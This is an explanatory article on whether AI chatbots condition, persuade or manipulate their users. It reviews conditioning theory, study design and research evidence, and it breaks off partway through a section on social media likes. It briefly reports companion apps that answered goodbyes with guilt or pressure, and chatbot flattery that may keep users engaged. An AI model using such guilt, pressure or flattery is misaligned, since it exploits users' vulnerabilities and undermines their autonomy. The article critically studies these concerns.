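# Do AI chatbots condition their users? The evidence on conditioning, persuasion and manipulation

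## What do conditioning, persuasion and manipulation mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever a person types. Companies then adjust these models, partly by training them on human feedback, which moves them towards answers that people rate highly.

Conditioning, persuasion and manipulation are different things, though people who worry about chatbots' effects on users often use the words interchangeably. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing a good argument has been persuaded. Someone who picks up their phone whenever a queue gets boring, because doing so has usually been rewarding, has been conditioned, even if none of their beliefs have changed. Evidence of persuasion is therefore not evidence of conditioning, and neither is enough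 to show manipulation.

### Conditioning

Conditioning is a basic form of learning with two types, classical and operant. Classical conditioning means learning to respond to a neutral signal because it has repeatedly come with something that already produces a response. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov rang a bell, gave a dog some food, and repeated this until the dog salivated at the bell. Strong events need very little repetition. A tone that comes just before a mild shock will frighten a rat after one or two pairings, according to Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, an open textbook chapter. Pairing alone is not quite enough, though. If a dog already expects food when it hears a bell, adding a light to the bell teaches it almost nothing about the light, because the food comes as no surprise.

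Operant conditioning is a change in how often someone does something, caused by the consequences of doing it. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the underlying rule, that satisfying results make an action more likely, and B. F. Skinner built a research programme on it. In Skinner's standard experiment, a rat happens to press a lever in its cage, gets a food pellet, and starts pressing more often. Pavlov's dog salivates by reflex when it hears the bell, whereas the rat can press the lever or leave it alone.

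The key term is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The definition goes entirely by effect. In Oxford University Press' *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, a reinforcer is any consequence that strengthens a behaviour or makes its repetition more likely. So a treat that someone enjoys, but that leaves their behaviour as it was, is not a reinforcer. (This is easy to forget when the treat is a pleasant conversation.)

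For example, a four-year-old whines at a supermarket checkout with a shelf of sweets, and a parent hands over a chocolate bar. The checkout is the cue, the whining is the behaviour, and the chocolate is the consequence. If the child whines more on later trips because of the chocolate, that is positive reinforcement, where "positive" means only that the consequence adds something.

The parent is learning too, because giving in stops the whining. If that relief makes the parent give in sooner next week, this is negative reinforcement, which strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning*, another open textbook, gives the example of a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. Punishment, which people often confuse with negative reinforcement, makes a behaviour less frequent. The parent could punish the whining by adding something unpleasant,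 such as a scolding, or by removing something the child likes, such as tonight's cartoon.

Classical conditioning goes on at the same time. After enough trips, the crackle of the wrapper makes the child's mouth water before any chocolate appears. Signals like this also affect operant behaviour. Rats, for example, work harder for food when a cue in the cage indicates that food is near.

Now suppose the parent decides to be firmer and stops giving chocolate for grumbling, but still gives in to whining. A few weeks later, the parent gives in only to shouting. The parent has unintentionally produced a tantrum by shaping, which means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a final behaviour while ceasing to reinforce the earlier ones. Skinner used shaping to teach pigeons to play ping-pong.

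A reinforcement schedule is the rule that fixes which instances of a behaviour earn reinforcement. Chocolate for every tantrum is a continuous schedule, and it is the quickest way to establish a behaviour. Chocolate for only some tantrums is an intermittent schedule, and OpenStax describes how the pattern of behaviour depends on the details:

- On a fixed ratio schedule every fourth tantrum, say, pays off. Behaviour is frequent, with a pause after each reward.
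- On a variable ratio schedule one tantrum in four pays off on average, but unpredictably. Behaviour is frequent and steady. Gambling is the usual example.
- On a fixed interval schedule the first tantrum after a set time, say a week since the last chocolate, pays off. Behaviour is moderate, with marked pauses.
- On a variable interval schedule that waiting time changes unpredictably. Behaviour is moderate but steady, as when people check Facebook.

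Eventually the parent stops buying chocolate altogether, and the tantrums die away. Psychologists call this extinction, the decline of a conditioned behaviour once its reinforcement stops. It takes longer after an intermittent schedule than after a continuous one. One theory is that a child on an intermittent schedule has learned to keep going through a run of refusals, because chocolate has sometimes followed them.

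Extinction does not necessarily erase the original learning. Pavlov (1927) wrote in *Conditioned Reflexes* that extinction only "temporarily" turns the signal into an inhibitory one. The tantrums may reappear after a month without shopping (spontaneous recovery) or in a different shop (renewal). They may also return if the child has been getting stickers from the parent for helping to pack the bags and the stickers run out. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, call this last effect resurgence, the return of an old behaviour when conditions for its more recent replacement get worse.

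A reinforcer's power depends on what else is on offer, so a child with a good toy in the trolley will fight less hard for chocolate. Noba makes the same point about alcohol and drugs, which may be less reinforcing for someone whose life is full of other rewards, such as achievement at work or love from family. Long practice also turns deliberate actions into habits. A rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar water will stop if the sugar water later becomes associated with illness, so it was evidently pressing to get the sugar water. After months of practice, it keeps pressing despite the association with illness.

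Conditioning can happen without anyone intending it, as with the tantrums in the queue. Actions that become more frequent through accidental pairings with a reinforcer are called superstitious behaviour. With a sticker chart, by contrast, the parent picks the behaviour and arranges the reward to get it. This is directed conditioning, in which some party, or an optimising system (software that adjusts itself to increase some number), sets the consequences so as to produce a particular behaviour. The distinction is central to any accusation against a company, because even light switches condition people in the undirected sense.

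### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, is changing a person's belief or action by giving them reasons or information they can inspect and reject. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion almost the same way, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots.

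Other writers use "persuasion" more broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) explicitly includes deception, as well as tactics such as relationship-building and hijacking attention. A claim that AI is "highly persuasive" can therefore mean that it argues well or that it lies well, an ambiguity the narrow sense avoids.

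Persuasion in the narrow sense is defined by its method, whatever its result, so it can still do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a person who is convinced by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. Susser and colleagues call it "hidden influence", in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. One way to do this is to lie. In their example, a person gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother. A manipulator can also exploit guilt, desire, or mental shortcuts such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

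El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It also does so in ways likely to degrade the quality or independence of users' decisions. The definition does not require intent, which seems sensible for chatbots, since otherwise judging any case would require first deciding whether a program can intend anything.

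Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and adds that some philosophers doubt any definition can cover every case.

The first concerns a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear this than when they hear that 10% of patients die, although the information is the same. The figure is true and the patient can question it, so this looks like persuasion. But if the surgeon chose the wording to make the patient more likely to agree, it looks like manipulation, because the patient probably won't notice the effect. Defenders of such nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences on a choice) reply that the surgeon has to put one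 figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this hardly excuses one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. This answer seems right, but it only rebuts the defenders' excuse and leaves open whether the surgeon's wording is manipulative.

The other example is a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues class the shaming as manipulative. But a client who feels shamed usually knows what the coach is doing, so Susser and colleagues would say the coach has at most tried and failed to manipulate, because the influence isn't hidden. A philosopher who thinks of manipulation as pressure short of coercion would call it manipulation. The theories divide in the same way over the child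 in the supermarket queue, who hides nothing. The coach also mixes argument and shame in a single conversation. Because of mixtures like this, El-Sayed and colleagues consider the distinction between persuasion and manipulation important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice".

Conditioning and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. The philosopher Eric Cave, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts "crude behavioral conditioning" as manipulative because it works without engaging the person's conscious concerns. The same encyclopedia entry cautions that popular accounts of conditioning, hypnosis and subliminal advertising almost certainly exaggerate their power wildly. Conditioning can also be done openly, as with a sticker chart, and the child can probably explain how the chart works. Manipulation doesn't require conditioning either,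 since a single lie is manipulative.

Calling an influence manipulative also doesn't establish how much harm it does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be targeted by manipulation and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology takes away people's autonomy therefore has to test that claim.

| | Conditioning | Persuasion | Manipulation |
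|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | How often someone does something, or how they react to a signal | A belief or an action | A belief, feeling or choice |
| What does the work? | Consequences of the behaviour, or a signal that comes with something significant | Reasons and information that the person can inspect | Deception, or a way round the person's reasoning |
| Does it need repetition? | Usually, though one or two frightening events can be enough | No | No |
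| What happens when the influence stops? | The behaviour declines (extinction) but can return | The change can last for as long as the reasons still convince | A false belief can outlast the lie; discovering the trick may undo it |
| Must anyone intend it? | No, though directed conditioning has a party or system that aims at the behaviour | Normally yes | Disputed |

Researchers could test for conditioning by removing the consequence that follows a behaviour. If the behaviour was conditioned, it should fade. A belief based on a reason doesn't need a continuing consequence, because the person keeps the reason. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The test is imperfect, because people forget arguments and behaviour that was rewarded intermittently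 can continue long after the last reward.

### How researchers measure influence

To show that a chatbot changed something, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They estimate this with a control group, people who don't get the treatment but otherwise resemble those who do. Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured.

In an invented example, researchers ask 2,000 residents of a city to rate their support for a planned tram line from 0 to 100, and the average is 51. They randomly assign 1,000 residents to a chatbot that argues for the tram and 1,000 to a chatbot that discusses cooking. That week the local paper reports that the tram will cost twice as much as planned. Afterwards the cooking group averages 50 and the tram group 54, so the effect of the tram chatbot is 4 points. If the researchers had only compared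 the tram group with its own starting point, they would have found an effect of 3 points, because the newspaper story had lowered support in both groups.

Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures this; it is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If the SD is 20, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the control group lie between 30 and 70, and an effect of this size would move a resident from the middle of that group past about 8% of its members.

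Dividing by the SD allows comparisons between studies that used different scales, but the result also depends on how much people's answers vary. In a group of tram enthusiasts, who mostly agree with each other, the SD might be only 10, and the same 4 points would equal 0.4 SD.

The researchers also ask whether people would vote for the tram. In the control group 48% say yes, compared with 53% in the tram group. This is an increase of 5 percentage points (53 − 48), or a relative increase of about 10% (5 ÷ 48). Either figure would be accurate in a headline.

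Chance alone would produce some gap between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 20, the 95% confidence interval around the 4-point effect runs from about 2.2 to 5.8. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

If only 500 of the 1,000 people assigned to the tram chatbot opened it, the 4 points are still the average effect on all 1,000. If the chatbot had no effect on the 500 who didn't open it, and nobody in the control group used it, then its average effect on those who did open it must be 8 points, since 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Comparing the 500 who opened it with the whole control group could mislead, because people who choose to open a chat about trams may have liked trams already.

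The 8 points are the effect of the conversation on people who have it, and the 4 points are the effect of offering it when half of them accept. The effect on a whole city would depend on how many residents discuss trams with the chatbot. If everyone had it on their phone but only one in a hundred ever discussed trams with it, the average shift across the city would be about 0.08 points (8 × 0.01). This assumes that people who raise the subject unprompted respond like those who accepted the researchers' invitation, and they may not.

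## Does everyday chatbot use fit the definition of conditioning?

The tram chatbot changes opinions by arguing. Whether chatbots also condition people depends on what people do, mainly how often they come back and what they come back for.

Morgan and Ackerman (2026), in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, argue that conditioning is already happening, and they compare chatbots with social media and games. Social media platforms deliver highly rewarding content now and then, which keeps people scrolling. Games surround each action with what designers call "juicy feedback", such as flashing lights and messages like "Nice job". Morgan and Ackerman see counterparts in a chatbot's affirmation ("that's a brilliant idea!"), its responsiveness, and the continuity of the conversation. They suspect that praise is more potent from a chatbot than from a game, because people often see AI as a superior intellect.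 They also think it affects people most during creative work, when they are sharing half-formed ideas and are open to influence. Companies, for their part, have to show investors that people keep using their products. As a result, Morgan and Ackerman argue, users carry on chatting for the praise after they have finished the task.

This is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that has no new data and leaves the user studies to future work. The paper also asserts that a language model aims to keep the user interacting whether or not the user's own aims have been met, which is one of the claims that most needs evidence.

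### A user who keeps asking for reassurance

Reassurance is probably a better example than praise, because it's easier to see what the person gets out of it. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey started using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024, and over the next two years she turned to it more and more when she felt unsure of something. She would ask "Does this read as aggressive?", revise the email, and ask "How about now?" She also uploaded text messages to find out whether a new partner was losing interest.

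The cue here is a feeling of uncertainty, the behaviour is asking ChatGPT, and the consequence is relief. Since relief removes something unpleasant, this would be negative reinforcement, as with the parent who gives in to stop the whining. Hailey's use also varied with the cue. She asked several times a day during a breakup or while applying to graduate schools, but could go days without asking when life was calmer.

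Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, suggest that a chatbot might strengthen this loop more than a relative would, because relatives get tired of the question. A chatbot user can ask again, or regenerate the answer, until it fits the worry exactly. Zaboski and colleagues present this as an untested hypothesis and add that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would have the same effect.

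### Five requirements

A cue, a behaviour and a pleasant consequence in the right order don't yet amount to conditioning. Athabasca University's *Concept Definition* says that positive reinforcement has occurred only if a consequence depends on a behaviour, the behaviour becomes more likely, and it does so "because and only because" of that dependence. The same logic applies to relief. Adding extinction, and direction for the more serious accusation, gives five requirements:

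1. The consequence depends on the behaviour.
2. The behaviour becomes more frequent.
3. The consequence causes the increase, rather than information the person has gained.
4. The behaviour fades when the consequence stops.
5. For directed conditioning, some party or optimising system sets the consequences towards an end.

Chatbots easily meet the **dependence** criterion, since ChatGPT reassures Hailey only after she asks. But it matters which behaviour the consequence depends on. Praise that follows every message, good or bad, depends on sending a message, not on having a good idea, so it could make people send more messages but wouldn't make them better thinkers.

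**Frequency.** Hailey's use grew, but a breakup and a round of applications would have given her more to ask about anyway. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Those who interacted more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using chatbots later (an odds ratio of 1.95). This is a correlation, and people who like something more will tend both to use it heavily and to keep using it. Continued use also doesn't show that people used chatbots more often over time.

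**Cause** is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Suppose someone discovers that a chatbot can explain tax forms and starts asking about them every week. If hearing about it from a friend would have had the same effect, the information explains the increase, rather than reinforcement. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that users learn which phrasings bring useful replies, but this is ambiguous in the same way, because they could have learned the phrasings from a list of tips.

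Researchers could separate the two by studying pairs of users. One member of each pair would get reassurance only when they asked for it, and the other would get the same words at the same moments regardless of what they did. Both would have the same information, so if only the first came to ask more often, the cause would be that their reassurance depended on asking. A case report can't make this comparison, and Armstrong says that hers cannot establish causation.

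**Fading.** In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 active ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Two weeks after the block ended, the fourteen-day group reported spending about 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. However, among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, logged use did not differ significantly between the groups.

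In an extinction test, a rat can still press the lever but no longer gets food. In the equivalent test for a chatbot, users could still ask but would get nothing from asking. Blocking access doesn't test extinction because it stops users from asking at all.

Changes that companies make for their own reasons sometimes come closer to removing the reward while leaving the behavior possible. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) catalogues such changes. The companion app Soulmate shut down, which made the behavior itself impossible. Character.AI brought in a new model that altered how its characters behaved but left them available, which might have removed the reward for some users. To treat this as a test, researchers would need to know what each user had been coming for and whether the update removed it. Even then, a decline in use would only suggest conditioning, because people also stop using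 a tool when they notice that it no longer works.

Some chatbot replies seem to serve a company's interest in keeping users. Companion apps that answered a goodbye with guilt or pressure kept people chatting longer than apps in control conditions did, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). But prolonging a chat doesn't necessarily make someone come back more often, and it could well put them off.

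Reinforcement by relief is the natural explanation for Hailey's case, but nobody has tested it. Nothing in her case suggests that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, intended it.

### Does any useful tool do the same?

The claim that chatbots condition their users is true but not very informative if it means only that people come back because the chatbot helped them. A good kitchen knife and a bus that arrives on time reinforce their own use in the same way.

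People are sometimes more likely to keep using other products than a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 40 word-game players said they had kept playing, and 14 Replika users said they had kept chatting. As the researchers had predicted, the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games.

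This finding may not apply to people who choose a companion chatbot themselves. The researchers assigned the task and paid bonuses for doing it on most days, so money was reinforcing both activities until the study ended. Still, the finding counts against the view that a responsive, friendly chatbot is bound to hook people.

The better reply to the objection is that some reinforcement doesn't depend on usefulness. A knife stops being rewarding when there is nothing left to cut, but Morgan and Ackerman's user keeps chatting after the task is done. Hailey kept asking ChatGPT to predict whether graduate schools would accept her, even though the predictions made her more distressed. If such cases are common, the claim that chatbots reinforce their own use is more informative than the same claim about knives. Showing this would require measuring the praise or the relief separately from the help.

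### Is uneven quality like a slot machine?

Chatbot answers vary unpredictably in quality. The Milwaukee Independent, a news site, compares this to loot boxes, video game packages with random contents. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, cites earlier work that lists varying replies among the features that might encourage addictive use.

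But a slot machine's odds are fixed regardless of the player's skill, while a chatbot's success depends heavily on the question, and a clearer question usually helps. Most answers to ordinary requests are also good enough, which is closer to a continuous schedule than to a variable-ratio one.

Unpredictability alone isn't enough to meet the definition either. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment with long runs of success and a rare failure, and declines to call this reinforcement in the operant sense. The experiment measures a reaction to the failure, whereas a reinforcement schedule needs a subject that wants a reward and changes its behaviour to get more of it.

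In 2025, California legislators considered restricting something closer to a designed schedule. A draft bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The restriction was removed during negotiations, according to Built In, a technology news site.

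However, a reward schedule can work without anyone designing it. Fish bite unpredictably without anyone arranging it, and anglers keep fishing for hours. Someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the answer is right is also being rewarded after a varying number of presses. The objection therefore counts against the idea that companies built a slot machine, but it leaves open whether uneven answers make people more persistent. Researchers could test this by giving two groups answers of the same average quality, steady for one and erratic for the other, and then making the answers useless to both. If the slot-machine comparison holds, the group with the erratic answers should take longer to give up.

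### Does reinforcing use reinforce a belief?

Many people who worry about conditioning are really worried about beliefs. But for a behavior to count as reinforced, "the response that increases must be the one that produced the consequence", as Catania and Barto write in *Reinforcement*, an encyclopedia entry. If pressing a lever gives a rat a shock and the rat then jumps more, neither the pressing nor the jumping has been reinforced. Likewise, if friendly replies make someone open a chatbot more often, they have reinforced opening the chatbot, not the user's views on immigration.

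If a chatbot responded warmly whenever a user praised the tram line and coolly whenever the user criticised it, the user might well start praising the tram more. But the chatbot would have reinforced the praise, and people can praise something without believing what they say. A chatbot that agrees with everybody doesn't favour either opinion, so the tram's supporters and opponents would both learn that telling the chatbot their views is pleasant. Their beliefs might still grow stronger, but researchers would have to show that separately.

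### Habit or choice?

Even if reinforcement explains why someone keeps opening a chatbot, they could still have a good reason for opening it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of behavior that consequences build: goal-directed action, which people do to get a result, and habit, which a cue triggers whether or not they still want the result.

The test is to make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour persists, as with the rats whose sugar water became associated with illness. This differs from extinction, where the reward is still desirable but no longer comes. Experimenters also withhold or hide the reward during the test, so that people can't learn anything new from receiving it.

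Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did this with a phone app. Participants could open the app at any time to look for gold, which the researchers exchanged for real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about every third visit paid fifteen. The app notified some participants on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worth nothing.

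The study's regression estimates imply that visits then fell by about 88% after short training, and by 72% to 77% in the two groups with long training. Longer training apparently made the visits more habitual, but they still depended mostly on the value of the gold. A separate score of how far each person adjusted did not differ between short and long training.

Other attempts to produce habits in people through long practice have mostly failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that some apparent successes were misinterpreted. Earlier experiments had devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill, but a full person may still want snacks for later. When Vázquez-Millán's team made the reward cost money instead, most of their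 107 students adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training produced no more habit than one day. Habit-like behaviour was more common among students who had not understood that the reward was now worthless.

This makes Hailey's case hard to classify. She found herself reaching for ChatGPT without thinking and used it even when she knew it wasn't helping, which sounds like a habit. But she may still have hoped that the next answer would comfort her, in which case she still wanted the reward. How often someone uses a chatbot doesn't show whether they have a habit either. A tourist may open a map app ten times a day and stop on getting home. Yet in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, "habitual" use largely means frequent use.

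A chatbot version of the gold experiment seems feasible. Researchers could pay people for several weeks to answer quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Then they would stop paying for answers, charge a few pence each time someone opened the chatbot, and count how often people opened it anyway.

### Ordinary reinforcement and directed conditioning

Ordinary reinforcement doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Researchers could test for it by giving two groups the same information from the same chatbot and adding reassurance for one group. If that group comes back more often, and its visits decline after the researchers remove the reassurance, the reassurance was probably reinforcing the visits. Zaboski and colleagues propose a similar design for patients, which would vary features of the answer, such as its speed and certainty, while keeping its source the same.

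Showing directed conditioning requires that evidence and also evidence of how the replies were chosen. Company records might show that staff chose a style of reply because it brought users back. Where software chooses the replies, the relevant evidence is which metric it is set to increase and whether the replies change when engineers set a different one. A company that aims for more visits but doesn't get them has only attempted directed conditioning.

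Training on human feedback is a borderline case, because people may rate reassurance highly and also come back for it. If nobody intended the extra visits, the reinforcement is ordinary. It becomes directed if the company then compares several versions of the chatbot and keeps the one that brings people back most often.

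## Has conversation or software been shown to condition people?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that put a chatbot's approval on a reinforcement schedule, withdrew it, and measured whether people's behaviour faded. The closest evidence comes from psychologists' attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to condition people by approving of what they said, and from more recent studies of software that gives people likes or points.

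### Approving of plural nouns

The American psychologist Joel Greenspoon started the research on speech. In an experiment published in 1955, he asked people to say single words in any order they liked and murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun. They said more plural nouns than a control group that didn't hear the sound. People who heard "huh-uh" instead said fewer. Greenspoon briefly interviewed each person afterwards and excluded anyone who had noticed the connection from the analysis. According to *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, the rest could report neither the sound nor the change in their own speech.

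Researchers ran several hundred experiments of this kind over the following years, and most had positive results. But they sometimes conditioned a different response from the one they intended. When Salzinger and colleagues repeated the plural noun experiment, the words that became more frequent were mainly plurals ending in an "s" or "z" sound.

Reciting words one at a time is a long way from talking to someone.

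### Agreeing with opinions

In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), Verplanck tried the method in ordinary conversation. Seventeen students from a course on learning, who had already practised conditioning rats, started conversations with 24 people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most were the students' friends or roommates, and the topics included holidays, Marxism and Liberace.

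Each conversation had three ten-minute periods. In the first, the student secretly counted the other person's statements and how many of them began with a phrase like "I think" or "I believe". In the second, the student agreed with or paraphrased each of these opinions. In the third, the student either disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding altogether. With seven of the 24 people, the student instead agreed first, then stayed silent, then agreed again, to check that opinions didn't just become more common as a conversation went on.

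| Median share of statements that were opinions | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 people: counting only, then agreement or paraphrase, then disagreement or silence | 32% | 56% | 33% |
| 7 people: agreement, then silence, then agreement | 57% | 30% | 60% |

All 24 people gave a larger share of opinions when the student reinforced them, and for 21 of them the share fell when the reinforcement stopped. The 17 people in the main groups didn't talk more overall. They made a median of five to six statements a minute throughout, but phrased more of them as opinions during the second period. Nobody realised what was happening, although some got angry when the student began to disagree or went quiet. Verplanck later described the experiment to an acquaintance, who then tried it on him, and it worked without his noticing.

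In principle, this is a good test of conditioning, because the consequence depended on the behaviour, and the behaviour became more frequent, then faded when the consequence stopped. However, the students agreed with every opinion, so they reinforced stating opinions in general rather than any particular opinion.

The students are the weak point, because they knew what result to expect and had to reinforce and count at the same time. They mostly counted by making marks disguised as doodles, and only one of them made a tape recording. Verplanck considered whether they had made up their data and rejected the idea "without hesitation".

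In 1961, Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond reported trying to repeat the experiment faithfully with 19 student experimenters. Only two followed the procedure, and some of the others appeared to have invented part or all of their data. Four experienced experimenters couldn't complete the experiment either, because all 12 of their subjects left within ten minutes when the experimenter didn't react to them. Ulrich tried again with 151 students. About one in five completed the experiment as instructed, and the data from those who did showed no significant conditioning or extinction.

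Given these failures, we can't rely on much of Verplanck's data. But they don't show that agreement has no effect on how people talk, since most of the experimenters never delivered the treatment properly. Leaving when the other person goes silent might even be a kind of extinction, and seven of Verplanck's own subjects left or fell silent before their last ten minutes were up. But going silent on a friend is also rude and rather alarming, so people might leave for reasons unrelated to conditioning.

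More structured interviews sometimes changed what people said about a particular issue. Hildum and Brown found that saying "good" led people to express more favourable attitudes to an educational philosophy, though "mm-hmm" made no difference. Sullivan and Calvin tried to change opinions this way and failed. The successful studies only show what people said to the interviewer, and they may not say the same to anyone else. In one case study, therapists rewarded a patient's ordinary remarks and mildly punished delusional ones. The patient expressed fewer delusions to them, but not to other therapists. This was a single patient, but it suggests that a chatbot could change how someone talks to it without changing anything else about them.

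### Did people work out the rule?

Greenspoon's result attracted attention because people seemed to change their speech without knowing it. A more ordinary explanation is that they took "mm-hmm" as a hint that the experimenter wanted plural nouns, and complied.

The evidence favoured different explanations depending on how researchers questioned people afterwards. In a common version of the task, people saw cards showing a verb and six pronouns. They made up a sentence from each card, and the experimenter said "good" if it began with certain pronouns, such as "I" or "we". Levin, and later Spielberger and Levin, asked four standard questions after sessions like these. Even people whose answers suggested they were unaware of the rule had been conditioned. But when the researchers asked more specific questions, those who still couldn't describe the rule had done no better than the controls.

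Greenspoon replied that such persistent questioning leads people to the rule, so that they appear to have known it all along. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports a study that replaced the interview with an objective test of awareness to try to avoid this problem. Again, only the aware people improved. More trials didn't raise performance either, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each "good" automatically strengthens the habit a little.

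People can also guess the rule wrongly and still look conditioned. Dulany found that most of the people who had been successfully conditioned took the experimenter's sound as a cue to stay on the same topic. Someone who says "rubies", hears "mm-hmm" and continues with "emeralds" and "pearls" will produce many plural nouns without noticing that they are plural.

People who know the rule may not want to follow it. Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann told half of their subjects that "mm-hmm" would follow the behaviour under study, which was really the use of emotional words. Among them, those who believed the study was about their personal problems used fewer emotional words, while those who believed it was about their empathy used more.

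Verplanck thought the dispute was "regrettable". In *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, he complained that researchers kept repeating experiments on unsuitable behaviour, such as saying plural nouns. He also complained that these experiments confused the question of which class of behaviour was being strengthened with the question of whether "mm-hmm" and "good" were stable reinforcers.

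Rosenfeld and Baer defended the idea that people can be conditioned without being aware of it. They reasoned that people look for a rule because they know they are subjects in an experiment, so they told each subject that he or she was the experimenter. In their first version, an interviewer tried to reinforce a certain movement in an interviewee. The interviewee was really running the experiment, and used that movement to reinforce the interviewer's choice of words. The interviewee reversed the interviewer's preference between prompts seven times.

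Their second version, *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning* (1970), replaced the interviewee with a tape. Each subject thought they were speaking to a person over an intercom, whom they asked for one noun at a time and awarded points for fluent pronunciation. The tape played a fluently spoken noun if the subject phrased the request in a particular way, and a stumbling one otherwise. Rosenfeld and Baer repeatedly conditioned specific phrasings, and the subjects could not describe the rule or the change in their own behaviour. Using a tape removed much of the scope for human bias that had troubled Verplanck's study, but there were only two subjects.

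Researchers had a similar dispute about classical conditioning. Staats and Staats had reported conditioning people's attitudes to a word by repeatedly pairing it with words that had pleasant or unpleasant meanings. Page (1969) concluded that people had worked out what the experimenters wanted and responded accordingly. The psychologist William Brewer challenged the whole field in a 1974 chapter, *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. He argued that adults in conditioning experiments form conscious expectations about what leads to what and act on them.

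Researchers still disagree about whether people can be conditioned without being aware of it. In some experiments, people learned to blink at a tone that came just before a puff of air, even when they couldn't describe the connection, but critics doubt the measures of awareness. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009) argued, much as Brewer had, that human associative learning depends on conscious reasoning. Skora and colleagues (2021) looked for operant learning from cues too faint to see consciously and found none.

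If Brewer is right, adults can't be conditioned without noticing. But operant conditioning can work even when the person is aware of it, as with the sticker chart. A chatbot user could know that the chatbot is flattering them and still come back for more. Awareness matters mainly because people who notice an influence have a better chance of resisting it.

### Do likes reinforce posting?

There is better evidence that likes on social media condition people. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They treated posting like a rat pressing a lever for food, with likes as the reward, and asked whether people post sooner when their recent posts got more likes.

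Their model, which they adapted from research on animals, balances the effort of posting again quickly against the likes missed by waiting. In a simple version of the theory, let τ be the gap between posts, C a person's sensitivity to effort, and R the average reward per unit of time. The effort term is C/τ and the waiting term is Rτ. Their sum is smallest when τ = √(C/R), so the best gap gets shorter as the average reward rises. In Lindström's model, people adjust by trial and error rather than by calculation, according to whether each post earns more or less than they had come to expect.

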